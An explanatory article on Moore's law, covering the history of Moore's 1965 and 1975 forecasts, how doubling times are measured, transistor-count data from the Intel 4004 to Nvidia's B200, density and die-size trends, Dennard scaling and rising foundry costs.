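# Moore's law as an empirical trend, and what it implies for AI computing power

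## What does Moore's law say, and how is a doubling time measured?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore published a first version in 1965, when he directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, and revised it in 1975, after co-founding Intel. The law describes a trend in what the chip industry has managed to build and sell. No law of physics requires the trend to continue, and it could stop. Chip companies have still planned around it, and people who forecast the computing power available for AI rely on similar trends.

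Over the years, people have also come to use the name "Moore's law" for trends in transistor density, transistor cost and computer speed, which have changed at different rates. A claim that Moore's law still holds or has ended therefore means little until someone specifies the quantity and the doubling time.

### Transistors, wafers, dies and chips

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch that computers use to calculate and store data. In the early 1960s most circuits still consisted of separate transistors, resistors and capacitors that workers wired together by hand. An integrated circuit puts all of these components on one piece of silicon, with metal wiring on top.

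Factories make integrated circuits on wafers, which are thin round slices of silicon. Wafers were about an inch across in 1965, and the industry moved to 300 millimeters around 2002. The factory prints many copies of the same circuit on a wafer, then cuts it into pieces called dies. A die goes into a package with electrical connections, and people usually call the result a chip. A package can also hold several dies, and the chip's transistor count is then the total across all of them.

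Some dies don't work because of flaws in the silicon or the printing. The share that works is called the yield, and in the early 1960s low yield was a serious argument against integration. Moore recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors worked at the time. Critics assumed that transistors failed independently, so at 20 percent, a circuit of eight should work with probability 0.2 to the eighth power, or about once in 390,000 attempts. But as Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, defects occur in spots, and a spot that ruins one transistor usually ruins its neighbor too, so eight transistors packed close together work about as often as one.

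### The 1965 forecast

The trade magazine *Electronics* asked Moore in 1965 to predict the next ten years of the semiconductor business. Integrated circuits then cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and the military was the main customer. Moore wanted to persuade readers that integration would become the cheaper way to make electronics, so he based his prediction of doubling on an argument about cost.

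Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from the cost per component. A simple circuit costs about the same to make and package whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components lowers the cost of each. Past a certain point, extra components spoil so many dies that the cost per component rises again. A plot of cost per component against the number of components is therefore U-shaped, and its lowest point is the most economical circuit of that year. Moore put this minimum at 50 components in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

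The most economical number of components per circuit had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years. He therefore projected 65,000 components per circuit by 1975.

Moore had five data points, from a single transistor in 1959 to a Fairchild device with about sixty components that was not yet on sale. Doubling every year from one component in 1959 gives 64 in 1965 (six doublings) and 65,536 in 1975 (sixteen doublings). Moore's own round numbers do not quite match this rate. They go from 50 to 1,000 components in five years, which is a 20-fold rise, while five yearly doublings give a 32-fold rise.

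Later retellings tend to omit some details of this forecast. Moore counted components of every kind, including resistors, which often outnumbered transistors in early circuits. His forecast was for the number of components per circuit that gave the lowest cost per component, which is smaller than the largest number a factory could manage. It also did not require transistors to shrink. He calculated that a square inch had room for 250,000 components at the dimensions already in use, so 65,000 would fit on a quarter of a square inch.

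### The 1975 revision

Ten years later, the component count had roughly followed the annual-doubling trend, which implied about 65,000-fold growth since 1959. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke this growth into its sources. The area of the largest dies had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines let about 32 times as many components fit into the same area. Together these explain a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100, which Moore attributed to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components.

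The gains from cleverness were about to run out. Intel was working on a type of memory called a charge-coupled device (CCD), which packs its elements so tightly that Moore expected at most another factor of four from better packing. Of the sixteen doublings in sixteen years, 4.3 had come from larger dies, 5 from finer lines and 6.6 from cleverness. Without cleverness, there would be 9.3 doublings over the same sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore later explained that he had rounded the contribution of cleverness to half of the total "for simplicity's sake", which gives the well-known doubling time of two years.

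In his 1975 paper, Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen over the next few years, reaching two years "by the end of the decade", because the CCD memories in Intel's laboratory seemed capable of sustaining several more annual doublings. But alpha particles, a form of radiation, came off the packaging material and erased stored bits. Intel gave up on the line after one product, and the slower pace began immediately. Five years of annual doubling give a factor of 32, while five years of doubling every two years give 5.7, so a forecast that got the final rate right but assumed five more years of annual doubling would have been almost six times too high.

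In 1975 Moore also switched from describing the most economical circuits to describing the most complex ones, as Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. The change drew little notice. Around this time Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, gave the trend its name.

### Where "18 months" comes from

The familiar 18-month version of Moore's law describes the doubling of computer performance rather than transistor count. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, told chip designers "I never said 18 months" and credited the figure to a colleague at Intel, whom Kanellos (2003), in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, identifies as David House. According to an interview in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, House reasoned that if the transistor count doubles every two years and the transistors also get faster, performance should double sooner, in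 about 18 months. His estimate was fairly close to the improvement Moore reported for Intel's processors, about 50 percent a year since 1971, or a doubling about every 20 months.

The economist Kenneth Flamm, in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), traces the 18-month figure to DRAM, a computer's working memory, instead. From the mid-1970s, manufacturers brought out a new generation of DRAM chips about every three years, and each chip held four times as many bits as the last. That is equivalent to doubling every 18 months, which in Flamm's account became a de facto revision of the law.

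Both stories can be true, because House was talking about processor performance and the DRAM pattern is about memory chip capacity. Tuomi's chronology is consistent with both. In the 1980s people described the law as transistor counts doubling every 18 months, which resembles the DRAM pattern. By the early 1990s the usual version was processor power doubling every 18 months, which resembles House's claim. But 18 months is too short a doubling time for the transistor count of processors. Mack's article in IEEE Spectrum reports logic chips doubling about every two years since the early 1970s, and memory chips about every 18 months.

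### Four quantities under one name

A chip's transistor count is easy to confuse with its transistor density, which is the count divided by the area of silicon. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), for example, introduces a chart of transistors per chip as a chart of "transistor density". A manufacturer can raise the count without raising the density by making a larger die. In Moore's 1975 figures, the count had grown about 65,000-fold but the density only about 3,200-fold. Density can also rise while the count stays the same. A chip for a toy or a car may need no more transistors than its predecessor, in which case higher density makes the die smaller and cheaper.

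Cost per transistor is a further step away. Intel's *Press Kit* joins it to the count, with a doubling every two years and "minimal rise in cost", but these are two claims that can come apart. Flamm writes the link as an identity:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a unit of silicon area × area per transistor

If the processing cost per area of working silicon (what remains after yield losses) stays constant, the cost of a transistor falls by 21 percent a year when density doubles every three years, and by about 29 percent a year when it doubles every two. But if the processing cost per area rises as fast as density, the cost of a transistor stops falling, even while density and transistor count keep rising.

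Computing performance depends on much more than the number of transistors. Mollick (2006), a history of the law, gives the example of Intel's 486 processor. The 1989 model ran 20 million instructions per second, an improved version in 1990 ran 27 million, and another in 1991 ran 41 million. Performance had doubled in two years with no change in the transistor count. House's reasoning also depended on transistors getting faster as they shrank, which mostly stopped in the mid-2000s, when Dennard scaling (the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power) broke down.

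Moore observed that the term "Moore's law" had come to cover almost anything in the industry that looks like a straight line on semilog paper.

### Growth rates and doubling times

If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, it multiplies by (1 + g) each year, and after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g) to the power T. The doubling time is the T for which this equals 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

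T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), or, the other way round, g = 2^(1/T) − 1

where T is in years and ln is the natural logarithm. For a doubling time of two years, g is the square root of 2 minus 1, or 0.41. A two-year doubling is therefore growth of 41 percent a year (not 50, because the second year's growth builds on the first year's). Moore's figure of 50 percent a year for processor performance gives T = 0.693 / 0.405 = 1.71 years, which is his 20 months.

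Small differences in the doubling time become very large if the trend runs for long enough:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 26 months | 38% | 25-fold | 600-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | 10-fold | 100-fold |

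Over 20 years, doubling every 18 months produces about ten times as much growth as doubling every two years. If the doubling time lengthens from two years to three, growth over the same period falls by another factor of about ten.

Percentages need some care too, because there are two ways to state them. Mollick fitted a curve to the density of 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and reported growth of 31 percent a year, or a doubling about every 26 months. Put 31 percent into the formula above and the answer is 31 months. The likely explanation is that the 31 percent is a continuous rate, the r in a curve of the form e^(rt), for which the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 27 months. Growth from one year to the next would then be 36 percent. (The result is also slower than the 18 months for DRAM capacity. That is no contradiction, since capacity per chip also rose because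 the dies got larger.)

### Straight lines on logarithmic charts

On an ordinary chart, anything that doubles every two years looks flat for decades and then shoots up. On a logarithmic chart, every doubling covers the same vertical distance, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 1 million to 2 million. Constant percentage growth is therefore a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Moore used a scale on which each step up was one doubling, and his line rose one step a year.

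To measure a doubling time, an analyst takes the base-2 logarithm of each chip's transistor count and fits a straight line to the values over time, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time in years is one divided by the slope. For example, a slope of 0.5 means the count doubles every two years.

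The slope is hard to judge by eye, so it is worth calculating. In *More on Moore's Law*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Brenner pointed out that the line on a chart of Intel processors had a doubling time of about 26 months, while the caption gave a factor of four every three years, which is a doubling time of 18 months. Over 25 years, the first rate multiplies the count by about 3,000 and the second by about 100,000.

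A fit also depends on which chips the analyst includes and how their components are counted. Moore's 1975 chart ended with a memory device that held 16,384 bits. Tuomi noticed that the chart puts this device at about 32,000 components, while Moore's breakdown of the causes implies about 64,000. Measured from 64 components in 1965, these three numbers give doubling times of 15, 13 and 12 months. The chart also has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Mollick found that Moore had explained this in a 1979 paper, saying he left them out because hardly any product of those years came close to the potential limit. That is a fair choice for plotting the limit of what the industry could make, but Mollick argues that the line would look much less regular with the missing chips included.

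## How closely have transistor counts followed a two-year doubling since 1971?

Intel's 4004, the first microprocessor on a single chip, had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's B200, a graphics processor (GPU) that data centers use for AI, had 208 billion in 2024. The first figure comes from *CPU DB* (2012), by Danowitz, Kelley, Mao and colleagues, and the second from *54 Years of Data* (2026), an anonymous web page that sets the same two chips side by side. Together they allow a quick check of Moore's law:

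growth in transistor count = 208 billion / 2,300 ≈ 90 million-fold

number of doublings = log₂(90 million) ≈ 26.4

doubling time = 53 years / 26.4 ≈ 2.0 years

Doubling the 4004's transistor count every two years from 1971 gives 218 billion in 2024, and the B200 has 5 percent fewer than that. However, the B200 package holds two dies with 104 billion transistors each. Counting only one die gives a doubling time of 2.1 years.

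The chip-analysis firm TechInsights, in *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (2021), ran the same check on an earlier Nvidia GPU. Doubling every two years from the 4004 gives 54 billion transistors in 2020, which matches Nvidia's A100 of that year. TechInsights called the record "amazingly consistent" with Moore's prediction. *Neuromorphic engineering* (2024), a later article on brain-inspired chips, also starts from 2,300 transistors and ends with a GPU of 200 billion. It says the law has held for more than half a century.

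### A half-century average can hide a slow decade

Comparing two chips does rule out some doubling rates for the period as a whole. A chip in 2024 would have had about 100 trillion transistors if counts had doubled every 18 months since 1971, and fewer than 500 million if they had doubled every three years.

But the comparison is weak evidence about growth in any one decade. If an industry doubled its transistor counts every two years for 40 years and then every three years for ten, it would get 20 doublings in the first 40 years and 3.3 in the last ten. That averages out to one doubling every 2.1 years, the same as for a single B200 die. Yet over the final decade the counts would have grown 10-fold instead of 32-fold, leaving anyone who had planned on two-year doubling with less than a third of the transistors they expected.

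The choice of the final chip also has little effect on the estimated doubling time. A 2024 chip with a tenth as many transistors as the B200, roughly the count of a high-end phone processor, gives a doubling time of 2.3 years, because a tenfold difference is only 3.3 of the 26 doublings over 53 years. Finding out whether the pace has changed requires many chips and a separate fit for each period.

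### Which chips each dataset counts

Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2026) is a chart of transistors per microprocessor from 1971 to 2021, with numbers from a public collection that Karl Rupp maintains. Where Rupp has several processors for one year, the chart includes only the one with the highest count. (An explanatory article by Our World in Data describes its interactive chart as showing the average count, which would be a different and lower series.)

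Taking the yearly maximum is a reasonable way to track what the industry can make, and it is close to what Moore did in 1975. But the maximum also rises when the range of products widens. If one company starts selling a few customers an expensive processor twice as large as any before it, the yearly record doubles even if every other chip stays the same. The chart also ends in 2021, so it leaves out the most recent years.

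*CPU DB*, a database from a Stanford research group, covers a broader sample of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers over 40 years, including many that never held the record for transistor count. However, it dates from 2012, and most of the argument about a slowdown concerns the years since.

*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) used a larger collection of more than 4,000 CPUs and GPUs, including chips from those years, and found that transistor counts were still growing exponentially. Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and die sizes for its mainstream processors in the mid-2010s, which left a gap in the CPU data from 2014 to 2017. The CPU trend before the gap relies on Intel's chips, and AMD's large new processors continued it afterward. This is evidence that at least one manufacturer kept up, but it doesn't show whether Intel did.

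The newest dataset, a public database of CPUs and GPUs, appeared on November 17, 2026. Jonathan Koomey and Zachary Schmidt began compiling the CPU data about five years earlier with funding from a client at Sony PlayStation, and later joined with Neil Thompson of MIT (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). The MIT team wants to add more specialized chips. The database builds on CPU DB and Rupp's collection, so its early decades are not an independent check on theirs.

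A month before the release, Koomey previewed the CPU results in *What's next for computing?* (2026) and wrote that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The evidence is a chart with one point for each year from 1975 to 2025, a regression line through the whole period, and a line for doubling every two years. CPUs have fallen below the two-year line, but Koomey's posts do not state a doubling time in the text.

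Each point on Koomey's chart is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the transistor counts and converting the result back. For three chips with 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion transistors, the geometric mean is 10 billion, while the ordinary average is 37 billion. The geometric mean describes a typical CPU well because one giant chip can't dominate it, but it also depends on what companies choose to sell. Adding a second 1-billion-transistor chip to the example lowers the geometric mean to 5.6 billion, even though the industry can still make the same chips as before. Some of the shortfall on Koomey's chart could therefore come from a changing mix of products.

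A regression line is straight, so its slope gives only an average pace. If it climbs less steeply than the two-year line, CPUs have averaged more than two years per doubling since 1975, but the pace may have been constant throughout. A slowdown would show up as yearly averages falling increasingly below the regression line in the later years, or as a longer doubling time in a separate fit to those years.

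### Doubling times by period

Two sources give separate fits for different periods. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) used early Fairchild circuits and Intel processors from 1959 to 2013. For each year, they chose the product with the highest transistor density, then fitted two straight lines to the logarithms of the chosen products' transistor counts.

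The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026) covers later years, using data through 2026 from Wikipedia's table of microprocessors. It is a weak source because the website is anonymous and publishes machine-run regressions, but it documents its method.

| Source | Chips | Period | Doubling time of transistor count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burg and Ausubel | densest Fairchild or Intel chip each year | first phase, from 1959 | 14 months |
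| Burg and Ausubel | densest Fairchild or Intel chip each year | second phase, to 2013 | 25 months |
| The Stochastic Parrot | all 247 chips | 1970–2026 | 2.12 years (2.05 to 2.20) |
| The Stochastic Parrot | 123 chips | 1970–2009 | 2.08 years (1.95 to 2.23) |
| The Stochastic Parrot | 124 chips | 2009–2026 | 2.44 years (1.96 to 3.24) |
| The Stochastic Parrot | 76 chips | 2017–2026 | 1.87 years (1.51 to 2.44) |

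The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals. The two sources agree well up to about 2010, since Burg and Ausubel's 25 months is 2.08 years, which matches the other source's estimate for 1970–2009.

After 2009, the best estimate of the doubling time is longer, at 2.44 years. The Stochastic Parrot tested whether the change in slope could be chance and got a p-value of 0.16, so a difference this large would turn up about one time in six even if the pace had stayed the same. The site concludes that it can't confirm a slowdown. It can't confirm a steady pace either, because the interval for 2009–2026 runs from just under two years to more than three. Over those 17 years, doubling every two years multiplies the count by about 360, and doubling every three years multiplies it by about 50. The sample of 124 chips can't separate these outcomes because the later chips have very little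 in common. They include phone processors, GPUs, AI accelerators and server modules with several dies, while the early entries are nearly all single-die CPUs.

The site also reports that R², the share of the variation that the fitted line explains, fell from 0.88 before 2009 to 0.35 after, which it attributes to a wider mix of products. But part of the drop comes from the shorter period. Transistor counts grow less in 17 years than in 39, so the same scatter around the line makes up a larger share of the total variation.

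In the table, transistor counts grew faster in the last decade than in any other period since 1970. The rate for 2009–2026 as a whole is slower, which suggests that growth slumped in the early 2010s and then recovered, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure. If the recovery is real, it came in the same years that packages with several dies and very large AI chips first appeared in the table, and both can raise the transistor count without any improvement in the transistors themselves.

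### Density grew more slowly, and in waves

Burg and Ausubel repeated their fit with transistor density to separate the effect of smaller transistors from that of larger dies. Density doubled every 17 months in the first phase and every 33 months from 1973 on. Die area doubled every 8.3 years.

Since count equals density times area, the growth rates of density and area should add up to the growth rate of the count. In doublings per month, for the second phase:

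1/33 + 1/100 ≈ 1/25

The three estimates are consistent, and they imply that larger dies supplied about a quarter of the doublings in transistor count after 1973. Over 40 years, doubling every 25 months multiplies the count by about 600,000, while doubling every 33 months multiplies density by about 24,000. Intel's density growth was therefore already well short of a two-year doubling during the decades that people remember as the law's best.

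The two straight lines turned out to be a poor description of density anyway. All the data points since 1999 lie well above the fitted line, and a good fit would leave points scattered on both sides. Burg and Ausubel therefore tried S-shaped curves, which begin with exponential growth and then level off. A single curve has the form

density(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

where K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of growth, and τ is the year in which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Adding several such curves together gives a series of waves. With two curves, one centered on 1979 and the other on 2008, the fit improved even after a penalty for the extra parameters. (The score they used, the corrected Akaike information criterion, fell from −26 to −40, and lower is better.)

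Looking more closely at changes in the growth rate, they identified six shorter waves. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely moved for at least three. Tenfold growth over a nine-year cycle is one doubling every 2.7 years, or 33 months, which matches the long-run average. But measurements taken only during the six-year rise would give a doubling time of about 22 months, and measurements taken only during the pause would show almost no growth. If density does behave like this, three or four flat years are weak evidence that the trend has ended.

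The finding that density grew unevenly seems well supported, but the number of waves, six, and their regular nine-year cycle are much less certain. The six curves have 18 adjustable numbers, and the data consist of at most one chip per year for 55 years. The procedure for finding waves looked for steep rises followed by flat stretches and gave preference to the flat stretches. The densest chip on sale will tend to improve in steps in any case, because new manufacturing processes arrive every few years.

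The two-curve version also failed to predict later transistor densities. Its second ceiling is 10 million transistors per square millimeter. A chip-printing machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimeters at a time, so an ordinary die can't be larger than 858 square millimeters. Each B200 die has 104 billion transistors and must therefore have at least 121 million per square millimeter, twelve times the ceiling. The B200 is a GPU from a different manufacturer, but that hardly explains a factor of twelve, and the ceiling is mostly a result of the data ending in 2013.

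### Large dies, shared packages and whole wafers

The chips that hold the current records all use a lot of silicon. According to PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025*, a table from a power-electronics trade fair, AMD held the GPU record with 153 billion transistors until Nvidia overtook it in late 2024, and Nvidia still held the record in December 2025. Both companies' record counts are very near what a two-year doubling from the 4004 would give, which is 154 billion in 2023 and 218 billion in 2024.

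*54 Years of Data* lists a newer Nvidia GPU, Rubin, with 336 billion transistors and dates it to 2025, although PCIM's December table does not list it as the record holder. The two-year line reaches 309 billion in 2025 and 437 billion in 2026, so Rubin is 9 percent above the line if dated to 2025 and 23 percent below it if dated to 2026.

*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* found that smaller transistors alone could not increase transistor counts as fast as Moore's law predicts, and that the largest GPU dies had been growing. These dies cannot grow beyond 858 square millimeters.

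Beyond that limit, manufacturers put several dies in one package. Intel's Pentium Pro did this in 1995, with its processor and fast cache memory on separate dies, according to a history of data-center processors by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The record GPUs now depend on this practice. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 had 54 billion transistors on one die, and its B200 of 2024 had 208 billion on two. The count per package doubled every 2.1 years, while the count per die rose from 54 billion to 104 billion, a doubling time of 4.2 years. Two chips four years apart give only a rough estimate, but about half of the doublings in that period came from adding the second die.

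That second die doubles the transistor count only once, which equals two years of progress on Moore's schedule. To double it again this way, Nvidia would need four dies, and then eight. The extra silicon also costs money, so doubling the transistors by doubling the area does not make each transistor cheaper.

The usual transistor counts for GPUs also leave out the high-bandwidth memory in the same package. Nvidia's figure of 208 billion for the B200 covers only its two GPU dies. The memory stacks beside them hold several times as many transistors, because each bit of memory needs its own. Excluding them is sensible for comparing processors, but it means that even "transistors per package" is a convention.

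The American AI company Cerebras makes a single processor, the WSE-3, from a whole 300-millimeter wafer. It has 4 trillion transistors, about 19 times as many as the B200. Ending the original calculation with the WSE-3 instead of the B200 would shorten the doubling time since 1971 to 1.7 years. But the WSE-3's transistors are less tightly packed. The largest square that fits on the wafer has an area of 45,000 square millimeters, which gives roughly 89 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with at least 121 million for the B200. PCIM lists the WSE-3 apart from ordinary GPUs, which seems right because factories have always printed a whole wafer of transistors at once, and Cerebras simply doesn't cut the wafer into separate chips.

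### Has the law held or slowed?

Much of this disagreement comes from people measuring different things. TechInsights found transistor counts "amazingly consistent" with the law, but also wrote of the law's "stagnation" in *History of the Microprocessor, Part 3*. Both statements could be correct, because the second was about the cost of a transistor, which by 2012 was no longer falling as fast as Moore had predicted.

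Koomey's chart and the GPU records are compatible for a similar reason. The average CPU can fall below the two-year line while the largest GPU package stays on it. Koomey's series is the better source for the transistor count of a typical new CPU, and the GPU records are better for the biggest AI chips.

Some versions of Moore's law are so loose that no slowdown could disprove them. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) defines the law as a doubling every N months, notes that N has tended to increase, and finds the law "still there in 2022". Even a doubling every ten years would satisfy that definition. The two-year version is the one worth testing because transistor counts could disprove it.

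*54 Years of Data* quotes Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, as saying in 2023 that the doubling was "closer to every three years". Transistor counts in the record GPU packages have doubled faster than that, but the figure is plausible for density. Burg and Ausubel's ceiling of 10 million transistors per square millimeter is a reasonable estimate for Intel's densest chips of 2013, and Nvidia's B200 had at least 121 million per square millimeter in 2024. This twelvefold growth in 11 years is a doubling about every 3.1 years. The true pace was probably somewhat faster, since Nvidia did not use the densest manufacturing process available in 2024.

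Whether three years is a slowdown depends on the baseline. It is only slightly slower than the 33-month average for density from 1973 to 2013, but it is much slower than the two years people usually associate with the law, and slower than Intel's pace during the rapid growth around 2008.

If density doubles only every three years, the silicon area in each GPU package has to double every six years for the trend of transistor counts doubling every two years to continue. Intel's die area took 8.3 years to double in the period Burg and Ausubel studied, and Intel could still add that area by making a single die larger. The biggest GPU dies are already close to the largest size that can be printed, so nearly all of the extra area now has to come from putting more dies in each package.

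## Why did transistors shrink and cheapen so regularly, and what slowed them?

Chip makers raise transistor density by moving to a new technology node, a generation of equipment and materials that can print finer patterns. A machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a photomask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chemicals then etch the pattern into the material underneath. Making one chip has historically taken 10 to 30 different photomasks. The narrowest line the machine can reliably print limits how small a transistor can be.

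According to Flamm, a new node typically cut that width by 30 percent. A transistor shrinks in both length and width, so its new area as a share of the old one is

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

With each new node, the same circuit needs about half as much silicon, so density roughly doubles. New nodes came about every three years until the mid-1990s, and about every two years from then until 2014.

### From smaller transistors to cheaper ones

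A smaller transistor is cheaper only if the silicon it sits on does not become much more expensive. In Flamm's identity, the cost of a transistor is the processing cost per unit area times the area per transistor. If the processing cost per unit area stays constant, each node halves the cost of a transistor by halving its area. The cost then falls 21 percent a year with a new node every three years (0.5^(1/3) = 0.79) and 29 percent a year with one every two years (0.5^(1/2) = 0.71).

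The cost of processing a square centimeter of silicon rose 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998. With a new node every three years, that would have slowed the yearly fall in cost per transistor from 21 percent to 16 percent. But yields improved over the same period, so the cost per square centimeter of working silicon rose more slowly.

In 2015 Intel showed its shareholders how the two terms had moved since 2002. It kept the dollar amounts secret by setting everything to 1 at the 130 nm node, and Flamm read the values off the chart:

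| Year | Node | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Processing a given area of silicon cost 2.5 times as much in 2014 as in 2002, but a transistor needed only about 4 percent as much area, so its cost fell to 11 percent of the 2002 level. (Multiplying the rounded figures gives 10 percent.) The cost per transistor fell by an average of 17 percent a year, and would have fallen by about 23 percent a year if processing costs had stayed constant.

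At most of these nodes, the area per transistor fell by 38 percent instead of 50 percent, mainly because the wiring between transistors became more complex. Density therefore doubled about every 2.6 years, even though Intel released a new node every two years. This is close to the 33 months that Burg and Ausubel found for Intel's densest chips.

Flamm finds it puzzling that the area shrank by exactly 38 percent five times in a row, and suspects that Intel used a long-run trend instead of measured averages. The figures also probably exclude research and development. They are better evidence for the overall decline than for any single step.

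### Larger wafers, and the one that never came

Intel's index begins at the node where the industry last moved to a larger wafer, so it excludes the savings from larger wafers that had done most to hold down processing costs. Many steps, such as coating and etching, cost nearly as much for a small wafer as for a large one. A 300-millimeter wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimeter wafer, so the switch around 2002 sharply reduced the cost per unit of area. Earlier switches had done the same, which is why processing costs rose only slowly over the long run.

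In 2005 Intel expected the next wafer size, 450 millimeters, to arrive with the 22 nm node. Intel reached that node in 2012 on 300-millimeter wafers, which the industry still uses. The switch probably failed because equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly every machine in the factory for only a handful of customers large enough to buy them. ASML, the leading maker of chip-printing machines, paused its 450-millimeter work in 2013. Larger wafers also save little on printing, one of the most expensive steps, because the machine exposes a wafer one small field at a time.

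### How the industry kept to a schedule

A new node needs printing machines, masks, coatings, etching tools and design software that all work at the new dimensions, and different companies make them. A supplier that finished years early would have had no customers, and one that finished late could delay everyone else.

In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, sponsored a shared roadmap to introduce new nodes faster and help US companies compete. It grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which coordinated suppliers around the world. Flamm credits this planning with shortening the interval between nodes from three years to two.

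The earlier pace may have been less regular than "every three years" suggests. William Holt, who ran Intel's manufacturing, wrote in *Moore's Law: A Path Going Forward* (2016) that intervals were commonly three years in the 1970s and then ranged from one to five years until the "concerted effort" of the 1990s. Intel also had reason to hurry because it was three years behind DRAM makers in 1991. It caught up only in 1997, so some of its early two-year steps were to nodes that other companies already had in production.

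Holt quotes Moore as saying in 2015 that the law had gone from a measure of the industry to "something that more or less drives the industry". The trend was thus regular partly because companies aimed to keep to it. That makes it weaker evidence about the future than a natural regularity would be, because suppliers can coordinate around a shared target, but the target can't make the next node affordable or physically possible.

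### 2004: clock speeds stall

Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule now called Dennard scaling in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

where capacitance measures how much charge the transistor needs for each volt. Shrinking every dimension by 30 percent multiplies the capacitance by 0.7. If the voltage also drops by 30 percent, the transistor can switch about 1.43 times as often. Power is then 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49 of its former value. The transistor uses half the power in half the area, so a chip of the same size can have twice as many transistors, all of them faster, without giving off more heat.

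Voltage could not keep falling as transistors shrank. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage for the transistor to stay fast. But as the threshold falls, the current that leaks through the transistor when it is off grows exponentially. Once the voltage stopped falling, each new node multiplied the power per transistor by 0.7 (capacitance) × 1 (voltage squared) × 1.43 (clock frequency) = 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the area, which doubles the heat per unit area. Even with no increase in clock frequency, the heat per unit area rises by 43 percent at each node.

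Clock speeds stalled around 2003 and 2004. Intel canceled two processor designs in 2004, and for about a decade afterward its fastest chips ran at roughly 4 billion cycles per second. Flamm found that Intel's desktop processors improved on the non-scientific programs in a standard test set by 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, 33 percent from 2000 to 2004, and 17 percent from 2005 to 2016. Performance had doubled every year and a half in the first period but took more than four years to double in the last, while transistors kept getting smaller and cheaper.

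Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores speed up only the work that a program can divide among them. By Amdahl's law, if 90 percent of a job can run in parallel, 16 cores finish it 6.4 times as fast as one, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. Heat also limits how many cores can run at once. Researchers projected that by 2018 as much as half of a chip would have to stay switched off at any moment, and they called the switched-off part "dark silicon".

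Gains in energy efficiency slowed as well. Koomey found in 2010 that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, a trend now known as Koomey's law. He and Samuel Naffziger of AMD returned to the data in 2016 and found a doubling time of about 2.6 years since 2000. Efficiency improves 83-fold in a decade at the first rate and 14-fold at the second. Good design can still beat the average for a while. AMD made its laptop processors 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years, and Koomey checked the figures. AI chips have a separate efficiency trend, which depends heavily on design.

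### 2012: the dispute over foundry costs

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design chips and pay a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to make them. A study that Flamm cites found that the quality-adjusted prices foundries charged for processed wafers fell by 16 percent in 2005 but by only 8 percent in 2010. When the 20 and 22 nm nodes arrived around 2012, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained publicly that the cost of a transistor was hardly falling any more, or had even risen. Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation and made graphics processors at 28 nm for five years.

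Many charts from these years show costs rising after 28 nm. Greg Yeric of the chip designer Arm pointed out in a conference talk, described in a blog post by the design-software company Cadence, that they all came from one report by the consultancy IBS, and that the report relied on a model. Foundries publish very little about their costs. But the complaint about costs has other support. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nm. Nvidia and AMD also skipped a node, which they would have had little reason to do if it had made their chips much cheaper.

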